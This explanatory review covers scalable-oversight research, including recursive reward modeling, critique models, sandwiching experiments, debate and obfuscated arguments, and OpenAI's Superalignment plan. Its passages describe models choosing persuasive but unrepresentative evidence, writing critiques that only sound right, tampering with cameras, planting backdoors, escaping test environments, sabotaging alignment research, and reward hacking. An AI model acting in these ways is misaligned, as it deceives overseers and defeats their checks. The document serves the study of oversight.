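Ratings for whole-book summaries were clearly lower than ratings for any single step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to accumulated errors, since each step starts with the mistakes of the step below and adds its own.

In one example, from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level up could not notice the mistake, because the instructions were to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. If one candidate summary repeated the false proposal and another left it out, the first might well be the better summary under those instructions.

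Summarizing a book in stages can lose information even when no single step contains a mistake. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and by then the summary of the early chapters has already left it out. Resentment between two characters may build through fifty details, none important enough to include in a summary of its own passage.

Labellers also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the training signal became noisier where the model already had poor material. Conversely, further training at height 0 generally led to better ratings at height 1.

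Wu and colleagues had considered a better design, in which the labeller would use the lower summaries only as a guide and could go back to the book whenever something looked confusing or contradictory. The judgement at the top would then be about the book itself. They didn't build this version because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have complicated the software and the labelling. Errors spread upward in their results partly because of the simpler design they used, so those results are weaker evidence about recursion in general than they might seem.

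A version of the model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the height 1 summaries that combine them, did about as well on whole books as versions trained at every height. The last of these full-tree models, which had the most training, was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues suggest possible causes, including too little tuning, noisy comparisons near the top of the tree, a poor mix of tasks and a bug, but they found none convincing. The recursive procedure clearly worked for summarising books, but the labels from its upper levels, which depended most on assistance, brought no measurable benefit.

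### Quotations as an aid to checking

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave evaluators a simpler kind of help. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations from the pages it visited, and write an answer citing them. It can be very hard to judge whether a claim is true, but a labeller can usually tell whether a quoted source supports it.

OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, each shown with its quotations, and trained reward models on about 16,000 of them. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, labellers preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser.

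The model picks the evidence for its own answer, and Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages it to choose quotations that labellers will find convincing, even if those quotations don't fairly represent what is known. As a remedy, they propose training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, which they regard as a simple case of recursive reward modeling.

### A model that criticises summaries

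A critique model points out flaws in another model's output or its own. This resembles Leike's 2018 example of the plan and its largest weakness. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested critique models on short summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They reasoned that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

Each summary covers one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one of their examples, the model places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objects that the answer should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions with summaries, based on over 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The data came in three rounds, and OpenAI trained a new model after each:

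1. Labellers wrote the questions and model answers.
2. Labellers read summaries written by the first model, listed their flaws in order of importance, and wrote improved versions. If they listed no flaws, the summary counted as perfect.
3. Labellers read 8 to 16 machine-written critiques of a summary and marked which ones were valid and helpful.

The training set for this task contained about 15,000 human critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. By imitating the labellers, the final model learned to write summaries, estimate the probability that a summary has a flaw, describe flaws, and estimate whether a critique is helpful. Because one network does all this, any information it has about a mistake when summarising should also be available when it writes a critique.

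In the main experiment, labellers had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Half of them saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of these with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who deliberately hid a serious flaw in theirs.

Labellers with help found about 50% more flaws and were not appreciably slower. Without help, labellers found flaws in 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found flaws in 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but the labellers also found more of the serious ones.

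A person who sees eight plausible complaints may accept some bad ones, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. Saunders and colleagues could check this with the misleading summaries, whose writers knew what they had hidden.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
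| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

So the help led labellers to real flaws and hardly affected the quality of the list. But even with it, they missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, in a task that took them about ten minutes at most. The people who hid these flaws also hadn't been trained against assisted judges, whereas an agent trained by RRM would be, extensively.

Another experiment from the same project is less favourable to RRM. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to show that critiques help people choose the better of two summaries, the kind of comparison reward modeling usually relies on. They took the combined verdict of five unaided labellers as the right answer. Human-written critiques made a single labeller more accurate, but model-written critiques brought only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the experiment because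 it needed too much labelling to show an effect.

The other finding concerns RRM's assumption that judging the help is easier than judging the original work. Labellers comparing critiques agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about the summaries. This does not support the assumption, although agreement is only a rough measure of difficulty and the labellers may have disagreed mostly about trivial critiques.

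The task was also fairly easy for people, which left little for a helper to add. Leike found this encouraging, since a critic that wasn't superhuman had helped a lot on a task that wasn't hard, though he allowed that the labellers might not have been very careful. Another limit is that a model trained to imitate human critiques is unlikely to point out a flaw that no labeller would have written down. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, with reinforcement learning.

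### The discriminator-critique gap

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues' model also estimates the probability that a summary is flawed, and this estimate may reflect problems missing from its critiques. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how well a model detects a flawed answer and how well it states the flaw in words a human accepts.

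Saunders and colleagues measured it by using each ability to choose between two answers:

1. The model writes two summaries in response to the same question.
2. The discriminator keeps the summary that it considers less likely to be flawed.
3. Separately, the model writes one critique of each summary. A human decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and keeps the summary with the less serious one.
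4. Labellers judge the quality of the summaries kept by each method, for example by how often they beat an ordinary summary from the same model.

If $W_D$ is the rate at which the discriminator's choices win and $W_C$ is the rate for the critique method, the gap is

$$W_D - W_C$$

Suppose the model puts the probability of a flaw at 80% for summary X and 30% for summary Y. The discriminator keeps Y. If the model's critique points out that X leaves out the ending, the human will probably keep Y as well. But if the critique only mentions a misspelled word in X, the human has little reason to reject it, and the missing ending goes unnoticed. A large gap means that the model's critiques often fail to show humans the flaws that the discriminator detects.

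On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. Bigger models gave helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did, even though the flaws were harder to spot. But their ability to detect flaws also improved, so the gap did not close. Showing the human eight critiques instead of one improved the human's choices, though they still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

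On artificial tasks with an automatic checker, the gap was positive for a type of logic puzzle but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for answering questions about a text. A negative gap, which seems to mean that a model can explain flaws it can't detect, arises because the critique method includes an outside check of whether each critique is valid, while the discriminator uses only its own estimate. This gives critiques an advantage, so the positive gap on summaries may well be an underestimate.

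A positive gap could also arise if the discriminator recognises the style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries and marks the text down without detecting any specific flaw. In that case, the gap doesn't come from the model leaving flaws it has detected out of its critiques.

The gap matters for RRM because people can only mark an output down for flaws they know about. Saunders and colleagues suggest that if a model can write good answers but can't explain why worse ones are worse, labellers could see no reason to prefer the good answers, and training would then move the model towards answers that merely look good. This is another case of over-optimization, in which the reward is wrong because the critic doesn't point out the flaws.

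Leike called the measured gap surprisingly small, and wrote that later attempts to produce a clear gap in toy tasks and in code had failed. But he was worried that the gap didn't shrink as models grew.

### Non-experts with an unreliable chatbot

The labellers in the OpenAI projects could have done the judging alone with enough time. Judging is harder when the model knows things that the person doesn't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied this case using *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before.

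In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the results. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors take part only at the end. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a system that knows more than anyone, but in the experiment, experts can tell them where they went wrong. The aim is to find methods reliable enough that the experts are no longer needed.

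Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not train it further, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had five. The model was a chatbot that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful, and it often got the answers wrong.

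| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Human with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four humans with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat their own unaided scores by 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories. They also beat the model's best result on its own by about ten points on both tasks, so they weren't just copying its answers. According to their notes, many learned to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, some posed each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation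 and then looked it up in the text.

The scores come from only four people per task, with 100 questions in each condition. Each group originally had a fifth member, who scored far higher without help than the others (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories) and beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left these two out because the design requires people who know less than the model. Excluding them is reasonable, but it makes it harder to see cases in which the help makes no difference.

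Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a system beyond human ability wouldn't have this advantage. It doesn't seem to have mattered much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

Overconfidence is the more serious problem. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on the exams and from 38% to 75% on the stories. When the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them. A reward model trained on these answers would learn the confident mistakes too.

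The chatbot was unreliable, but nobody had trained it to persuade these people. In the later story experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model on a flawed reward made people's judgements worse. The Anthropic experiment couldn't show whether the participants' questioning techniques would work against a model trained to get past them. Bowman and colleagues suggest debate as a harder test, because one of the debaters has to make the best case for a wrong answer.

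### How much of the recursion anyone had built

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* listed the book summaries, WebGPT and the critique model as examples of the company's work based on RRM. The book project came closest to the full procedure, using one network in all the roles. Saunders and colleagues did not train a new model on the assisted evaluations, but they named this as a possible next step, to be followed by critics that help train other critics.

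| Study | Levels of assistance trained | Did anyone train a successor on the assisted judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Usually three, since summaries at heights 0, 1 and 2 each help people judge the next height | Yes, but it was the same model, and training above height 1 brought no gain |
| Nakano and colleagues | One, with the answering model choosing its own quotations | Yes, using a reward model fitted to comparisons made with the quotations |
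| Saunders and colleagues | One, the critique model | No |
| Bowman and colleagues | None, since they used an existing chatbot unchanged | No |

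## OpenAI's 2022 plan and the objections to it

The assisted evaluators of 2021 and 2022 belonged to a larger plan, which OpenAI published in August 2022 in a statement by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan was for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it had three pillars:

1. Train AI systems with human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate AI systems.
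3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

OpenAI already relied on the first pillar for its products. It had used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 originally, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But RLHF assumes that people can judge a model's work accurately, so OpenAI didn't expect it to be enough for much more capable systems. The second pillar was meant to fill this gap, and OpenAI wrote that its main direction for that pillar at the time was "based on RRM".

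### A smaller goal for recursion

The third pillar changed the purpose of RRM. In 2018 Leike and colleagues hoped that recursion would extend human judgement to a very wide range of tasks. Four years later, OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of an alignment solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very hard. It would instead try to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. That system would help make its successors safer, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing its work.

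Leike had called this "a minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022, and it became the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. He defended it at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022, writing that RRM would not scale indefinitely but only had to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

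This goal is easier because an automated researcher doesn't need to know much biology or physics, connect to the internet, remember things from one job to the next, or pursue goals over long periods. It can even fail to mention flaws it has detected, as long as people can find them another way. And since it doesn't compete with other products, its developers can use safety methods that make it slower or more expensive.

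The goal is harder in one respect, because the system's research would influence how people build the next generation of AI, which gives a system with bad aims a way to gain power. Leike concluded that people would need to check its work more strictly than most, and should discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

### Is research easier to review than to do?

The plan depends on the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. As long as this holds, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI system that produces the work being evaluated. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike drew evidence for this from well beyond computer science. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Companies put far less effort into assessing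 employees than the employees put into their jobs, and he argued that companies wouldn't bother if the assessments were worthless.

His most relevant figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time. OpenAI's own labellers agreed with each other only about 70 to 80% of the time on much smaller tasks.

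The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would still agree on 62.5% of papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepts, or about 11.5% of all submissions. So reviewers recognise the best work but are unreliable on the rest. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claimed only that the figures support the premise for the task of writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

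He also argued that if good alignment research were as hard to recognise as to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so research by humans would struggle too. That seems right, but an AI system trained on reviewers' approval might learn to write papers that fool them, which human researchers rarely try to do.

Leike gave several counterexamples himself. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of food supplements can't check the ingredients without a laboratory, and the market is full of bad products.

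Two more of his examples are closer to the plan and should probably count for more than the football fans, because they involve code and an automated researcher would write a great deal of it. In the first, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave. A reviewer who doesn't know this would find nothing wrong with the training code. In the second, a reviewer worries that a program might break out of its test environment, so they can't simply run it to see what happens. It might then be easier to write a new program than to find the hidden flaw in the old one.

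### Judgements that lead back to people

The alternative to evaluating hard tasks is to train a system on easier ones and trust that its good behaviour carries over. In a 2023 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called the extreme version "the RLHF YOLO story", which is to collect a lot of feedback and hope for the best.

He objected to generalization only when developers rely on it without evaluating the results. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* he wrote that these developers are "flying blind", because they may not learn that generalization has failed until far too late. A reward model also generalizes when it scores behaviour that no person has looked at, but people label a random sample of the same tasks, so they can tell when its predictions go wrong.

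He therefore wanted people to be able to trace any judgement back, level by level, to human judgements. Suppose an assistant reports that the statistics in a research paper are sound. The reviewer doesn't have to check this every time, but they must be able to break the report into parts, get help with those, and eventually reach something they can judge for themselves. Leike wanted this supervision to continue after a system's release, so that there would always be some chance that a person would check what it did.

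He also proposed a way to measure whether the assistance works. Experimenters deliberately make an answer worse and see whether people with assistance can tell it from the original, and how long they take. They can then compare different kinds of help using the same labellers and model.

But being able to check any part of an argument is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which part to check. Experiments with debate had run into this problem two years earlier.

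### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but the *obfuscated arguments* problem remained. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew where the mistake was.

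They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. In a slightly simplified version, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor up to its square root. The debater splits the numbers up to the square root into a lower and an upper range and claims that neither contains a factor. One of the two claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 possible ranges, only one of which contains a factor.

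The trick works without any number theory. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater picks some statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true and makes two claims:

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

Exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false. An opponent who can't tell whether $A$ is true can't tell which claim is false. The debater can defend either claim by the same method for as long as the debate lasts.

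The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, every step the judge checks in a complicated argument seems fine, while one side insists that the argument contains an error but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. The physics questions worried them more, since they found no reliable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart there. Two of the honest arguments were less than half written out and already had around 30 steps each. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

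They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find any mistake, or robust enough to still hold despite a few mistakes. They expected the problem to affect iterated amplification too, where someone might split a question into parts that the model can't answer. RRM has a similar weakness. If a plan rests on a thousand steps and the critic can't find the bad one, the person evaluating it has no specific reason to reject the plan.

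*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why debaters may be unable to write out a whole argument for someone to check. An AI system's own calculation may be fairly short, but breaking it into steps that people can judge could make it far too long even for the AI to produce. Recursive methods are supposed to make it unnecessary to write out every step.

### Knowledge that a model can't explain

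In obfuscated arguments, neither side can locate the mistake. A different problem arises when a model has the relevant information but its supervisors can't access it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. A planning program uses the model to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine whatever really happens. The model has to represent the tampering to predict the footage, but nothing in its training makes it report the tampering.

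ARC sees the core difficulty as translating between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC wrote that for every training method it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would answer simple questions wrongly despite having the right information. It added that such cases might or might not come up in practice.

Leike discussed a version of the problem that affects RRM directly. A hypothetical system predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain them to people, and it uses these predictions to design a drug. An equally capable assistant can't explain them either. The developers could run a trial, but it might miss side effects that take many years to appear. In this case people with AI assistance are no better at evaluating drugs than the system is at designing them, so RRM doesn't help unless there is enough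 of a safety margin to learn from real outcomes.

### Rejecting what lacks evidence

Leike's answer in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* begins with the example of testing whether a number is prime. He thought RRM could easily supervise this task, because people can learn why the fast test works and accept its result as evidence. The hard cases are those where a model has only a reliable "intuition".

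Suppose a model writes a program that works only if some number $N$ is prime, but it can't give any evidence that $N$ is prime. The assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and people throw the program away. They don't need to know whether the model had a correct intuition that $N$ is prime or was trying to slip in a bug. They will sometimes discard good work and have to use a slower program, a loss that researchers call an *alignment tax*. Leike thought that even a large tax might be acceptable for alignment research. He also doubted that the problem was common, given how small the discriminator-critique gap was.

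This is a good answer when the missing evidence is easy to notice and there is another way to do the job. It doesn't help with a drug that has no substitute. Leike acknowledged that without some other technique, people would have to do such tasks themselves, which is impossible if the tasks are beyond them. Developers who compete with each other may also be unwilling to accept the tax.

The answer is even weaker against obfuscated arguments, because these come with evidence. Every step has some support, and almost any step a person checks will be correct. For the rule to work, the assistant would have to object that the whole argument is too fragile, and people would then have to reject honest arguments that are equally fragile. Training on this rule could also teach a model to supply whatever people accept as evidence, much as Nakano and colleagues feared with WebGPT's quotations.

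Leike hoped that researchers might get around the problem by reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal activations, as a recent paper had suggested. But in later tests by Anthropic, such methods became less accurate at recognising correct solutions to maths problems when the data also contained prominent features unrelated to correctness, such as flattery or unusual punctuation.

### Prover-estimator debate

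Theorists have since worked out much more precisely which arguments a judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. It has two players, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
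2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely these are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

At each level, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted. At the bottom level, the human verdict replaces the new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible reward grows with each level, so that an honest Alice who eventually catches a contradiction gains more than she lost at earlier levels.

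Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't do better than choose one at random, and she will usually pick a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same strategy at the next level, his error is likely to be about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it is very small. Bob wins by reporting his uncertainty honestly, whereas in the older form of debate he had to know which subclaim to attack.

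Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can earn a good reward whatever Bob does, and that against any dishonest Alice there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her reward low without needing vastly more computation than she uses. The result for honest answers needs two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then

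$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ is a fairly small number. Without stability the method is still safe, because dishonest arguments continue to lose, but honest ones can lose as well. There are other restrictions. Each claim can have only a few subclaims, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number, and the guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it.

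Those three and Brown-Cohen then removed the restriction to averages in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In its protocol, Alice also states the answer to each subclaim. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument.

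Their example is a claim that holds if most of the papers in a field support it. The table shows the calculation for 99 papers and adds a claim that requires all of them to be right.

| What Alice says | Fewest false subclaims if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the claim, and it needs 50 | 17 of 66 | 26% |
| 50 papers support the claim, and it needs 50 | 1 of 50 | 2% |
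| All 99 papers are right, and it needs all of them | 1 of 99 | 1% |

The first argument is stable, with $\rho$ at about 4. The other two are fragile, and Bob can't be sure of catching a lie without checking every paper that Alice relies on. If an argument has $d$ levels and each is stable, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least

$$\rho^{-d}$$

With three levels and $\rho = 4$, the chance of catching a lie in a single run is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch one with 95% probability. Checking every subclaim at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims per step would take 970,299 judgements.

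Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions. This confirms, at least in their model of debate, the limit that Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020.

The theory is partly good news for Leike's rule. People can reject fragile arguments without having to find the flaw, and they can check many stable ones with little effort. But the honest physics arguments from 2020 seem to have been fragile, since an error in any one of many steps could make them fail, and the new protocols would probably reject them too. Mathematical proofs are fragile in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. It is still unclear how much alignment research rests on stable arguments. The theory also assumes that the human answers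 at the bottom are correct, so it offers no protection if people repeatedly make the same mistake.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models of one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory, because the models were small, the debates were short, and the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments.

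Researchers at Google DeepMind had more success with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could check accuracy without relying on the AI judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's verdicts, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, training could raise both.

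### Biased assistants and dangerous researchers

OpenAI listed several limits of its plan in the original statement. One was that AI assistance could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. For example, if an assistant is slightly too lenient towards confident writing, people who rely on its reports may become more lenient too, and the next agent, trained on their judgments, may learn to write confidently. If that agent then helps to evaluate its successor, the bias may grow. OpenAI did not estimate how fast this might happen.

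OpenAI also admitted that the plan gave too little weight to interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and to robustness, a model's ability to handle unusual or hostile inputs. Lessons from models like InstructGPT might not carry over if AI changed abruptly. The hardest part of alignment might also be something other than the training signal, since a model could receive correct rewards in training and still learn a goal that makes it behave badly in new situations. Leike replied that developers with a trustworthy reward function could notice this and retrain the model, if they updated the reward function quickly enough to keep up with the new situations.

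Another objection was that most alignment research is ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots, so a system that can automate it can also make AI more capable, perhaps faster than anyone can make it safe. Leike thought that people would automate machine learning research anyway. A company could then speed up its safety work by giving it more computing power, which is easier than persuading researchers to change jobs, but it would still have to choose to put safety first.

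The most serious objection on OpenAI's list was that the least capable system that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it isn't properly aligned. In that case, people would have to solve the alignment problem before getting any help from AI. Leike associated a strong form of this objection with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation whose members argue that good alignment research takes a general ability to find creative ways of reaching goals. A system with that ability could also find ways to gain power.

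In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike answered that much weaker systems could clearly help, and that it should be possible to demonstrate this. His example was a theorem-proving program, which nobody has to trust because a simple proof checker can confirm each result. But this example doesn't address the difficulty, because RRM is meant for work that no such checker can confirm.

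Anthropic later described what happens if the models doing alignment research are themselves misaligned and have a reason to sabotage it. In the better case, developers realise they can't trust their best tools and lose most of the benefit. In the worse case, they trust the models anyway, and the models undermine the research without anyone noticing.

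## The Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set a deadline for Leike's plan by announcing a new team, Superalignment, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, co-led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

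Leike explained the plan that summer in two podcast interviews, one with Daniel Filan (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*) and one with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time or had on order, not of what it might buy later. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was raising its investment in more capable AI by much more. Leike thought the better comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and said the increase there was a lot more than threefold. The team had about 20 people. He didn't expect it to grow beyond 100 in the four years, because AI was supposed to do most of the work.

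The team therefore aimed first for an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, which would then work out how to align superintelligence. Leike expected AI to take over one type of task after another from everybody, rather than replace employees one by one. It would have to take over nearly all tasks, because people who still do 1% of the work themselves can produce at most 100 times as much as before. If they do 0.1%, the limit is 1,000 times.

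Leike expected the rest of the field to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments. His team's job would be to automate work on questions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve scalable oversight. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, and to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026. The team had already tried GPT-4 on research tasks and found it not very useful.

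Leike told Filan that the system wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small, self-contained jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without keeping the larger aim in mind. Leike answered that the prompt could describe the aim. Training would reward suggestions that a person found promising, without waiting years to see whether they paid off. That seems workable, but it depends entirely on how well the person can judge a research idea.

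### Where assisted evaluation fitted in

Leike told Wiblin that scalable oversight was "one of our main directions". It was mainly a way to train the automated researcher. The team wanted separate methods for testing the result, which it would keep out of training so that the model couldn't learn to pass them. Interpretability was one candidate. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, for example models that would run a harmless but suspicious-looking command whenever they could, and see whether its tests caught them.

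Five months before the announcement, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) sorted tasks by the level of recursion people need to judge them, with level 1 for tasks they can judge alone. Writing a large program is a level 2 task if people can confirm each bug that an assistant reports. But if proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test case, people may need another assistant to find mistakes in the test case, which would move the task up to level 3.

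Research can be sorted the same way. With level 2 supervision, people could get alignment research without any flaws that they would recognise once someone pointed them out. Leike agreed with an audience member that this would help a lot. In 2019 he had guessed that many tasks would need three to five levels, so the new goal required much less recursion. He also suspected that people already judge badly at the higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example.

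He saw one problem he couldn't solve. A capable system might be better than its trainers at identifying a task's level. If it can identify a level 4 task when its trainers can check only up to level 3, it can do anything on that task without their detecting it.

Filan raised the possibility that even the first assistant could learn to write critiques that sound right to people but aren't. People working with it would get better at finding things that merely sound wrong, and the next assistant would learn from their judgements. The process might then end up producing convincing critiques rather than correct ones. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things to find out about scalable oversight. He proposed measuring it by training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it took to get the model past the assisted judges.

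OpenAI had also tried asking people who couldn't program to find problems in code with AI assistance. According to Leike, they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". Assistance seems to help only if the judge already knows something about the subject.

### Relying on generalization

Even with good assistants, people can look at only a small part of what an AI system does. In 2022 Leike had proposed checking a random sample. By July 2023 he was more open to training a model on easy tasks and relying on it to behave well on hard ones, provided researchers understood when this works. He told Filan that Sutskever had often raised the question, and that Collin Burns was leading a new group to study it.

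Scalable oversight helps people judge hard tasks, while this alternative tries to get more out of the judgements they can already make. This is difficult because a model can draw different lessons from the same feedback. As Leike explained to Wiblin, RLHF trains a model to avoid mistakes that people find. The model could learn to avoid every mistake it can recognise, or only those that people would notice, and people who see only its answers couldn't tell the difference.

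Existing models gave mixed evidence about how well training generalizes. InstructGPT followed instructions in many languages after training almost entirely on English examples, although it sometimes answered a German request in English. ChatGPT learned to refuse to help with crimes, but users could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike didn't know why instruction-following generalized and refusals didn't, and he didn't think anyone else did either.

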